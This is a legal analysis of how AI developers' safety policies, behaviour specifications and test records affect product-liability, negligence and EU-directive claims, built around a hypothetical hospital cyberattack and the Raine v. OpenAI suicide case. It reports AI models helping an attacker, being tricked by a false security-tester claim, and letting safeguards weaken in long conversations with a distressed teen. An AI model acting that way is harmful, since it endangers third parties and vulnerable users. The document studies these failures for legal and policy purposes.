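Michael Sullivan, a carpenter, fell when the platform of his mobile scaffold gave way. He argued that the scaffold's design let a user accidentally move the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold complied with federal workplace regulations and a voluntary industry standard. The trial judge did not allow it, and the jury awarded $2.5 million.

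The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the result in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023). The lead opinion, which lacked a majority, treated compliance as evidence of the manufacturer's conduct rather than of the scaffold itself. An entire industry may follow a standard and still sell a dangerous design, and jurors might find it hard to ignore the industry's approval after hearing about it.

A Pennsylvania developer therefore probably could not use its safety policy to defend against a strict liability claim. The same reasoning would exclude a certificate showing that its management procedures met an ISO standard. The developer could still offer facts about the model, such as how often the released version refused to help with cyberattacks in tests. It would have to defend the safeguards it built and could not rely on its promises to build them.

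The hospital could lose evidence too. If keeping a promise counts as conduct, breaking one does too, and the developer could object to evidence of the two-week promise on that ground. The hospital could add a negligence claim to get the promise before the jury, but the developer could then defend against that claim by showing that it had followed industry custom. A plaintiff with strong technical evidence of a defect might prefer not to claim negligence.

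California takes a middle position. In a case there, William Kim's 2005 Toyota Tundra went off a mountain road after he swerved to avoid another vehicle. He and his wife claimed that the pickup was defective because electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, was only an optional extra. Toyota won after telling the jury that no manufacturer made the system standard on pickups at the time.

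In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict. A manufacturer may not argue that it was careful because it followed industry custom. But it may use custom as evidence about the design, for example to show that other manufacturers had studied the same feature and struck a similar balance between safety, cost and usefulness. Plaintiffs may also use custom, perhaps to show that a safer design was practical. A party that fears the jury will misuse the evidence can ask the judge to explain its limited purpose, which the Kims had not done.

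Under *Kim*, an AI developer could present evidence that several rivals had tried a stricter filter and dropped it because it stopped security staff from testing their own systems. The developer could not simply argue that its rivals promise less. Its own safety policy would help only where it explains a decision about the model, such as why the filter blocks some requests and not others. A schedule of staff meetings and test deadlines contains very little information about the design.

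Many other courts let jurors consider compliance more freely, without treating it as decisive. The Restatement (Third) treats compliance with safety statutes and regulations the same way. A product that complies may still be defective, though one that violates them is defective with respect to the risk they address. Courts have no reason to let a voluntary standard protect a manufacturer more than a regulation would, although some state statutes create a presumption that certain compliant products are not defective. In these states the developer has the best chance of getting its policy admitted.

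Hurwitz and Lu found that how courts treat safety standards in product cases often depends on the type of defect and on how willing a state is to bring negligence ideas into strict liability. Pennsylvania's exclusion of standards is easiest to justify when jurors ask what consumers expect. When jurors weigh risks against benefits, a standard that independent engineers wrote after years of accidents can contain useful information about both, and *Kim* allows jurors to consider it. That reason for admitting a standard is much weaker for an AI company's own policy, because nobody independent has endorsed how the policy balances risks and benefits.

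### Whether a behaviour specification is the intended design

A manufacturing defect is the hardest kind for a developer to defend against, because jurors only compare the product with its intended design. Neither industry custom nor a careful testing policy excuses a difference. The Supreme Court of California wrote in *Barker* that a product with this kind of defect differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other apparently identical units.

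A hospital suing over an attack that an AI model assisted could argue that the developer's behaviour specification records how the developer intended the model to behave. If the specification tells the model to refuse to help attack a hospital, and the model helps, the product has departed from its intended design. The hospital would not have to propose a safer design or prove that anyone at the company was careless.

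The best argument for this theory is that training a model resembles manufacturing. Staff decide how the model should behave, then use training to produce something close to that instead of writing the model's billions of numbers themselves, much as a factory makes bottles from drawings. The developer will reply that it always expected some bad answers, but a bottler that expects one bottle in 100,000 to burst is still strictly liable for the one that does. If a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with an attack, the one answer it gives is, like the burst bottle, rare, statistically predictable and contrary to what the maker wanted.

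The developer replies that the model that helped the attacker was identical to the one that refused someone else a minute earlier, whereas a cracked bottle differs physically from other bottles even before it bursts. Developers deliberately let chance influence a model's choice of words, so on this view occasional bad answers are part of the design.

*Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1989) supports the reply. A pilot's widow blamed chafed wiring for the crash of his F-16 fighter jet. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished products built in an unintended form from products built as intended that produce unwanted results. It put the alleged wiring problem in the second category, design. A model that has exactly the weights its developer chose to release, but sometimes breaks its specification, seems to belong there too.

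Unlike a blueprint, a specification describes how a model should behave but not the model itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not fully follow its own specification, the Model Spec. Such a departure does not prove that a model was built incorrectly, just as a skid does not prove that a car was, even if the carmaker intended its cars never to skid.

The reply is more convincing for most bad answers. The hospital's theory is stronger if something went wrong in producing this particular release. Staff might have released an earlier version by mistake, left out the malware filter in one region, or reversed the labels on a batch of training examples so that the model learned to help with requests it should refuse. The developer would then have released something other than what it intended, and the specification would help prove the difference. The hospital would need the developer's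 engineering records to find such a mistake.

If the hospital can't identify such a mistake, it can still use the specification in its design claim. A published statement that the model refuses hacking requests may affect what consumers expect. And if the model refuses most of these requests, the developer will have difficulty arguing that refusal was impossible.

### A malfunction rule for negligence

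Under the malfunction doctrine, jurors may infer a defect that the plaintiff can't identify if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and the evidence rules out other explanations. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants blamed the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to trial because the family's experts had offered evidence against the stove theory, even though they could not prove a specific fault in the refrigerator.

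Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar rule for negligence. The plaintiff would reach the jury without further evidence of breach if an AI model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong), or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. A summary in The ALI Adviser includes theft and deceit among its examples of such conduct.

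Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law because product liability misses some of the ways developers can cause harm. For instance, a company might use a dangerous model only internally, or let thieves steal its weights. Neither case looks much like the sale of a defective product. Negligence law can cover both, but the plaintiff normally has to prove what a careful company would have done, which may be hard for an outsider.

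Under the proposed rule, the hospital could reach a jury without first proving that careful developers test for two weeks. The developer could still defend itself by showing how careful it had been, which it could not do in a manufacturing-defect case. Its safety policy would again be useful to its defense if it had evidence of following the policy.

The hospital might not qualify. If the user had asked for routine maintenance and the model had broken into the hospital's systems on its own initiative, its conduct would closely resemble a crime, but in the example the user wanted the attack. A human assistant who knowingly helped would be an accomplice, while one who believed the user was an authorised security tester might have done nothing wrong. If the attacker tricked the model in that way, the hospital would have to argue that people can legitimately expect a model to resist the trick.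 The behaviour specification would be good evidence for that argument, especially if it gave a similar example.

An AI system's bad behaviour is also imperfect evidence that its developer was careless. The inference is strong when careful companies nearly always prevent that behaviour, as careful surgeons avoid leaving instruments inside patients. But AI developers don't yet know how to prevent every harmful action, so even careful developers will sometimes fail. The better reason for Ramakrishnan's rule is that the developer has the test results and can explain what happened, while the injured person usually cannot.

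### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so a version of the *Garcia* problem remains. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper's health column mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a painful reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI developer could argue that a harmful answer is like the column, while the claimant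 would say that the software behind the answer lacked a necessary safeguard.

A product is defective under the new directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning, and any relevant safety and cybersecurity requirements. They ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, so an injured person need not have read the company's statements. Advertising that a model reliably refuses hacking requests may raise the level of safety that the law requires.

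Following a voluntary policy is not a defence, but a company has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when it released the product or while the product was under its control. The test does not depend on what the company itself knew. If another week of standard misuse testing would have exposed the defect, a developer that stopped after four days cannot use this defence.

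Claimants in many European countries cannot demand documents as broadly as Americans can in discovery, but the directive gives them a narrower right. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the test results and the internal memo. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.

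The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, or in ordinary circumstances, caused the damage

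A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Breaking a voluntary safety policy does not trigger a presumption, but withholding the records that show the breach might. The malfunction presumption is stronger than Ramakrishnan's proposal because it requires the company to disprove the defect. Under the proposal, jurors could still find that the plaintiff had not proved negligence.

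Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they generally cannot make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive. However, they can keep existing rules that disallow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, if those rules meet the directive's conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules under the old directive. Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would keep the defence.

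If a state is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person cannot simply enforce it against a private company, because directives bind states. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where possible, but they cannot rewrite that law, so a claimant has to check both. A model released before the new rules apply stays under the old ones unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

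### The hospital's losses in California and the EU

Suppose a stricter malware filter would have cut the chance of the hospital's $50 million loss from 15% to 5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm. The filter would have cost $1 million to build and run and blocked legitimate security work worth $3 million, for a total cost of $4 million. Because that is less than the harm prevented, the design without the filter fails the risk-utility test on these numbers. If the blocked work were worth $6 million, the total would be $7 million and the developer would have the better argument. In California, the developer has to prove the filter's drawbacks once the hospital shows that the design caused the attack. Under *Kim*, it can support them with evidence of what its rivals learned.

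The hospital must then prove a loss that strict liability covers. Suppose the attack ruined $5 million of equipment, cost the hospital $15 million in revenue while that equipment was out of use, and cost another $30 million because managers shut down undamaged systems as a precaution. California would normally let the hospital claim $20 million for the equipment and the revenue lost because of the damage. The other $30 million could be barred by the rule against recovering purely financial losses.

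Under the EU directive, the hospital could claim none of this. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The same attack would therefore produce quite different claims:

| Loss | California strict liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's physical injury | Covered, if the patient sues | Covered, if the patient sues |
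| Ruined hospital equipment | Covered | Not covered |
| Corrupted hospital data | Depends on whether the court treats data as property | Not covered if the hospital used it for professional purposes |
| Revenue lost because of ruined equipment | Usually covered | Not covered |
| Revenue lost without injury or property damage | Usually not covered | Not covered |

A European hospital would have to rely on a contract or on national negligence law, which remains available alongside the directive. But a patient who suffered a brain injury because the attack delayed emergency surgery could sue the developer under the directive, and the criminal's part in the attack would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The patient would still need to prove a defect or establish a presumption of one. The developer would probably argue that a deliberate attack is not a reasonably foreseeable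 use and that the model did not obviously malfunction. The patient's lawyers could ask the court to order the developer to disclose the four days of test results. If the developer refused, it would have to prove that its model was not defective.

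## What a policy and its records show the company knew

The test results and memos that a developer hands over in a lawsuit can show what its staff knew before the release. That evidence matters even if a court refuses to treat the safety policy as a guide to reasonable care. The hospital can use the policy to show that the developer foresaw criminal hacking and could have done more to prevent it. It can use the memo to show that someone knowingly skipped the promised steps.

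### Foreseeability, feasibility and awareness

A developer whose policy provides for misuse testing can't easily call hacking unforeseeable, but it may still say that it could not have predicted a particular attack. Law360 reports that OpenAI has made this kind of argument in the Florida State University case. One user's intentions may matter a great deal to a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone. But in an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the hospital doesn't have to prove that the developer expected this attacker or this target.

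Still, developers list some dangers as a precaution, before their models can cause them. Listing a risk in a policy shows that the company thought the harm was possible, not that it thought it was likely. Test results and specific warnings from staff are better evidence of likelihood. Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 rely partly on such warnings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the complaints as saying that whistleblowers and other insiders had indicated that the company should have known its products were dangerous.

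A company's promise to use a safeguard is evidence that the safeguard was feasible. The evidence is stronger if the company had used it before. A developer that tested each of its last three models for two weeks will struggle to argue that two weeks was impractical for the next one. It can still argue that testing found nothing useful in the second week, because a feasible precaution may not be worthwhile.

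A recorded exception to the policy is evidence that the developer knew it was breaking its own rule. Because of the memo, the developer can't say that the release team miscounted the days or thought someone else had booked the reviewer. But it could have known that a test was missing without knowing that the model was dangerous, and the hospital will have to prove that the developer knew of the danger to get punitive damages.

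### Getting the memo to the jury

The hospital would first request the memo in discovery, along with drafts, messages about it and the results of the four days of testing. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that companies may face broad discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments even in cases they win. Once the developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it loses electronic messages it should have kept, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the messages were unfavourable, but only after finding that the developer meant to deprive the hospital of them.

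The developer's best chance of withholding the memo is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If the head of the release team wrote to the company's lawyer asking whether a four-day test would breach a contract, the developer could probably withhold that message. It could not withhold an ordinary release decision just because someone copied a lawyer into the email. Many documents have both legal and business purposes, and courts generally ask which was the main one.

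In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. If a privilege claim succeeded, the hospital could still question the head of the release team under oath about how long testing lasted and who decided to stop.

A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. It might cover an investigation that lawyers ordered after the attack, but it would not normally cover a memo that staff wrote before the release to record a business decision.

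Hearsay is a smaller obstacle, since the developer's own statements fall outside the rule when the hospital offers them. But the memo may contain someone else's words. Suppose its author wrote, "The outside tester thinks the malware filter is easy to bypass." The hospital would need a separate ground for admitting the tester's opinion under the hearsay rule if it wanted to prove that the filter was weak. It would not need one to prove only that the developer had received a warning, because a warning puts a company on notice whether or not it is correct.

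The developer would then ask the judge to exclude the memo as unfairly prejudicial. It would probably lose, because evidence is not unfair simply because it is damaging. It would have a better argument for excluding particular sentences. If the author had joked about hospitals with bad passwords, the judge might remove the joke and admit the rest. The judge could also exclude a passage about a different model with a different weakness, since jurors might punish the developer for that weakness instead.

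### Reports by outside evaluators

Some of the most useful evidence may come from outside evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit that surveyed the safety policies. These evaluators may get access to unreleased models, internal documents and staff. Like a lawyer's risk assessment, an evaluator's report may contain frank criticism that the company would prefer to keep private, but the law treats the two documents very differently.

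Unlike a lawyer, whose advice is confidential unless the client chooses to disclose it, an independent evaluator often assesses safety so that it can tell the public what it found. A confidentiality agreement may restrict what the evaluator publishes, but it does not create a privilege, so the hospital could subpoena the evaluator's notes. A court might order the parties to keep trade secrets from the public but let the hospital's lawyers and experts read them.

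Bringing an evaluator inside can also weaken protection for other documents. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider usually gives up attorney-client privilege in that advice. But work-product protection normally survives unless the company discloses the material to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to obtain.

The developer could try to avoid these problems by having its law firm hire the evaluator. Privilege can extend to a specialist who helps a lawyer understand technical facts in order to advise a client, as the Second Circuit held for an accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). But the arrangement has to serve that purpose. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it shared the resulting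 report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

A developer that promises outside review before every release would face the same difficulty. The review is part of its normal release process, so naming a law firm in the contract would probably not protect the review.

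An evaluator's report is also harder for the hospital to use at trial than the memo, because the developer did not write it. The hospital could use the report to show that the developer had notice. To prove that the findings were correct, the hospital might call the evaluator as a witness or show that the developer had adopted them, for example by publishing them with approval. The developer would face a similar obstacle if it wanted to rely on a favourable report, because it would have to expose the evaluator to questions about how much time and access the evaluator had.

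### Policies that change before or after an injury

Rule 407 keeps a developer's later improvements from being used to prove negligence in federal court, and since 1997 it has expressly covered product defects too. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is narrower. It excludes later precautions as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether that phrase covers strict liability claims.

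The case, *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), arose after a Scout, a four-wheel-drive vehicle, plunged into a canyon. The injured plaintiff blamed its aluminium gearbox. After the accident, the manufacturer began making the part from malleable iron, and the court held that the jury could hear about the change. The majority reasoned that the statute did not apply because strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning the improvement.

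If the developer added a stronger malware filter after the attack, the hospital could therefore use that change in a California state court to support its defect claim, but not to prove negligence. A federal court would normally exclude evidence of the new filter on both claims. Federal appeals courts have distinguished later precautions from the investigations that lead to them. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), for example, the Tenth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not exclude a stress test that the manufacturer carried out after a crash.

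Neither rule covers a company that weakened its policy before anyone was hurt, because both apply only to safety improvements made after an accident. The judge would instead apply the ordinary rules on relevance and unfair prejudice.

When many people sue over the same product, the date of each injury matters. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard in September after one user dies in April, then removes it in December, and another user is hurt in January. Rule 407 may keep the September improvement out of the first user's negligence case, but the second user can tell the jury about both changes.

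Protecting earlier revisions too would be reasonable in some respects. A company may drop a safeguard because it found a better one, or because the safeguard was blocking harmless requests. If every deletion later looks like a sign of guilt, the company may keep useless rules or avoid writing specific ones. But Rule 407 would be a poor model for this protection, because it encourages improvements, while a general rule for revisions would also hide reckless cuts. Jurors can tell improvements from reckless cuts if they hear why the company made the change, and the company is usually best able to explain that.

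### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

When Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, it explained why in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy describes a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

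Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the industry. It kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident other relevant developers are doing the same. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, repeats this reasoning.

The Future of Life Institute counts the change as a weakened pledge. Critics could object that a promise that depends on competitors may disappear exactly when competition makes it valuable. Every developer could also cite the others as its reason for continuing. Anthropic answers that third parties should govern all frontier developers, ideally through regulation. That is a coherent position on what society should do, but it doesn't help an injured person determine whether a particular release was careful.

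A plaintiff could use the revision to show that Anthropic had considered the danger of releasing models without adequate safeguards, and that it had once thought a unilateral promise workable. The defence could use Anthropic's explanation for the revision as evidence that the company had deliberated and was not indifferent to the danger. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders better than the alternatives do. A jury could therefore, in principle, consider Anthropic's claim that staying at the frontier makes the world safer, but the company would have to show that this particular release produced such a benefit and that better safeguards would have sacrificed it.

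The revision alone would prove little about causation, because a company can withdraw a promise and still keep the safeguard. In version 3.0, Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Someone hurt by a later model would have to show that the old commitment would have stopped or delayed that model's release, or that Anthropic reduced a protection after withdrawing the commitment.

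A plaintiff comparing versions would also have to distinguish rules that were weakened from rules that were only changed. In February, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, it replaced this with a threshold that is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A lawyer could not tell from the texts alone whether the new test is harder to meet, so a technical expert would have to explain.

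### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October, they amended their complaint to allege that the company had deliberately relaxed its safeguards on suicide. According to TIME, their lawyers said this changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct and could increase the damages.

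Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for the family, traces the alleged changes through OpenAI's published guidelines:

| Date | Alleged instruction to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
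| 12 February 2025 | Treat self-harm under a section on taking extra care in risky situations, instead of listing it as disallowed content |

The family uses this history to argue feasibility and awareness. They allege that ChatGPT had refused such requests for years and that OpenAI still used firm refusals to protect copyright. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to keep the old safeguard and chose to remove it. These changes came before Adam's death, so neither Rule 407 nor section 1151 bars evidence of them. OpenAI announced its parental controls after the lawsuit. In the California court, the family might be able to use those controls under *Ault* as evidence for the strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence.

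The family describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted definition covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager's statement that he is thinking about suicide does not clearly fit that definition. The later versions also prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI could argue that it replaced a blunt refusal with a more helpful response to people in distress. The family would answer that ChatGPT could not safely follow an instruction never to leave the conversation, especially if its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

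On that last point, the family quotes OpenAI. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a category concerning instructions for self-harm when the company tested it with isolated prompts. In longer exchanges, its score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025 with the launch of GPT-5. Later that month, it wrote that it had "learned over time" that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" during long interactions.

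These statements are good evidence that the weakness existed, but they are less clear about when OpenAI discovered it, because the company published them after Adam's death. The family's case on knowledge becomes much stronger if OpenAI's staff saw the lower score before April 2025. If they first ran the longer tests that summer, the better claim is that OpenAI should have run them earlier. The dates on the test records could settle this. The family also alleges, "on information and belief", that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after the 2024 change. That phrase means its lawyers expect to find proof.

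OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Its lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In its filing, OpenAI blamed the harm partly on his "failure to heed warnings" and on other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

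OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It did not discuss the changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's defence about the 100 referrals could help either side. Jurors might see a product that repeatedly urged a boy to seek help, or one that detected an emergency more than 100 times and kept the conversation going.

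No jury has heard this evidence. The *Raine* case is part of the coordinated proceeding in California, although the family opposed coordination before the San Francisco Superior Court, while OpenAI supported it. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. The public steps so far have concerned how to organise the cases and have not addressed whether relaxing the guidelines makes OpenAI liable.

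### When knowledge leads to punitive damages

Unlike compensation, which depends on the victim's loss, punitive damages depend mainly on how badly the defendant behaved. In California, a plaintiff seeking them must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must generally also connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent, meaning someone with real authority over company policy.

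*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how internal records can prove such disregard. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California motorway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in rear collisions. Its engineers knew of inexpensive ways to strengthen the system, but managers went ahead with production anyway.

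The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld it. The court thought a jury could find that Ford had consciously put profits ahead of safety by weighing the cost of repairs against deaths and injuries.

Negligence law encourages companies to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm expected without it, so a company should not be punished merely for making the comparison. The comparison is damaging when it shows that the precaution was worth its cost and the company skipped it anyway, or when the company counted its own likely legal bills but not the victims' losses. A developer that records why a test would add little safety is in a much better position than one that records only how much revenue a delay would cost.

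The hospital's chances of winning punitive damages would therefore depend heavily on what the memo contains:

| Reason recorded in the memo | Effect on negligence | Effect on punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Staff believed that automated tests had covered the same risks | Helps the developer if the belief was reasonable | Probably defeats the claim if the belief was honest |
| Staff thought more tests might find problems but wanted to meet the launch date | Helps the hospital | Uncertain without knowledge of a serious danger |
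| Executives knew that testers had found a way to attack hospitals and released the model unchanged | Strongly helps the hospital | Gives the hospital a strong claim |

Compliance with outside standards can be a more effective defence against punitive damages than against a negligence claim. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a nail-gun injury case, the Eighth Circuit applied Missouri law and rejected punitive damages against the manufacturer. It reasoned that following industry standards and custom tends to show that a company did not consciously disregard safety. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment Corp.* (2015), a federal court in Georgia also rejected punitive damages against a forklift manufacturer that had complied with industry standards.

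A careless company can still act in good faith. Suppose the developer had promised four days of testing, completed them, and sincerely believed they were enough. A jury might decide that any reasonable developer would have tested for longer, and award compensation, but it would find it much harder to conclude that the developer had consciously ignored the danger. Even in the original example, the four days of testing are some evidence of concern for safety.

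But the standards in *Drabik* and *Hernandez* came from outside the companies, so a developer's own policy deserves less weight here, as it does on breach. Compliance also does not protect a company that knows its safeguards are failing. The Pinto met the federal fuel-system standard in force when Ford built it, but Ford still had to pay because its managers knew what the crash tests had shown.

The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and that a ratio of one to one might be the limit when compensation is already substantial. If the hospital recovered $20 million for its equipment and the resulting lost revenue, punitive damages might add another $20 million. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so the developer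 would have to pay them itself. A damaging memo can therefore raise the settlement value of a case considerably.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for risks

If records of known dangers are so costly, companies might prefer not to create them. Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that regulators or credible third parties must make sure developers investigate.

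An example shows when the incentive is strongest. Suppose a study costs $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists and remains, there is a 30% chance that it causes a $50 million loss. Without the study, the victim has a 40% chance of winning in court. The developer's expected liability is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40 × $50 million = $1.2 million

If the developer does the study and can repair any flaw for $500,000, its expected cost is $1.1 million, including the study, and it avoids the liability. Investigating is slightly cheaper. But suppose a repair would mean a year's delay, and the developer expects to release the model whatever it finds. A record of the flaw would raise the victim's chance of winning to 90%:

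$1 million + (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.90 × $50 million) = $3.7 million

The developer now saves $2.5 million by not looking for dangers, even before counting punitive damages. This version of the problem fits frontier AI well, because researchers may discover dangerous behaviour before anyone knows how to fix it.

Courts have partly addressed this by making ignorance expensive too. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and required them to test their products. If skipping the study also gave the victim a 90% chance of winning, the developer's expected liability for skipping it would rise to $2.7 million, making it much cheaper to do the study and repair the flaw. But the victim must prove what the missing study would have found, which may be impossible if nobody has investigated the danger.

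The *Raine* case creates both incentives. OpenAI's longer tests produced a lower safety score, and publishing that score gave the family evidence. But the family also faults the company for relying on isolated prompts in earlier tests. A developer reading the complaint would learn that both publishing test results and failing to run the right tests can increase its legal risk.

Another reply is that companies investigate for reasons other than lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit relied on this in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), when it refused to create a privilege for a shipping company's routine pre-accident safety reviews. It thought companies already had strong reasons to do such reviews, including preventing accidents and the lawsuits that follow. AI developers similarly need to know when their models are unreliable, because customers will notice. In its February 2026 policy,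 Anthropic even planned to centralise logs of all critical development activities and search them for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems, which would create more evidence.

That reply is more convincing about whether companies will investigate than about how they will record the results. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews about how companies respond to data breaches. It reports that lawyers often restricted communication between investigators and the company, limited who could read the findings, and discouraged written recommendations for improving security. The companies still investigated, but their efforts to preserve privilege made it harder for their engineers to learn from the results. If AI developers copied this practice, liability could make their models less safe even if they kept running the same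 tests.

Legislators could protect some investigations from use in lawsuits, as they have in other fields. Parties to American damages suits cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident reports as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. A 2005 federal statute lets hospitals and doctors report errors confidentially to patient safety organisations, while ordinary medical records remain available to patients who sue. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis after an incident without protecting the original test results or the memo approving the release. A plaintiff would then lose the developer's useful explanation of what went wrong, and would have to pay its own experts to work it out from the logs.

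## When a safety policy is a public promise

Someone can also sue for misrepresentation, on the grounds that the company said something false in its safety policy and people acted on it. In the claims so far, the hospital used the developer's broken promise as evidence of another wrong, such as careless testing. The hospital never read the policy, so it would usually lose a misrepresentation claim. Customers, investors and governments have better prospects.

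### Facts, promises and praise

Statements of present fact, such as "We test every model for two weeks," are the easiest to sue over when false, because they are already true or false when the company writes them. To prove fraud, a customer must normally show that the statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Many states also allow a claim for negligent misrepresentation if the company believed the statement without reasonable grounds.

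Although breaking a promise about the future does not make it a lie, a company that promises something it never intends to do is misstating its present intentions. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed from the public, saying they would spend the money on altering buildings and buying horses and vans, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the English Court of Appeal held the directors liable to a lender.

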